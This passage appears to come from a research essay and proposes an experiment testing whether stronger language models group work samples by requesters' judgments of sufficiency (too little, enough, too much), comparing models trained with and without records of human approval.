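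Researchers could adapt the same methods to sufficiency. They might collect 1,000 pieces of work with the requests that prompted them, and ask the people who made the requests to mark each piece as too little, enough or too much. They could then check whether stronger models increasingly group the pieces by verdict, and not just by topic or length, using shuffled verdicts to estimate how much grouping to expect by chance. They would run this test on one set of models with ordinary training and another that had learned about code and physical processes from data without conversations, reviews or other records of human approval.

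If both sets grouped the work by verdict, and increasingly so as they improved, that would favour direct convergence. If only the first set did, it would favour convergence through people. The second set would be difficult to build, because programmers' preferences are visible in nearly all the code they have written. The groupings also couldn't show where either set put the limit, so the researchers would have to ask the models for verdicts on new work and compare them with those of the people who requested it.
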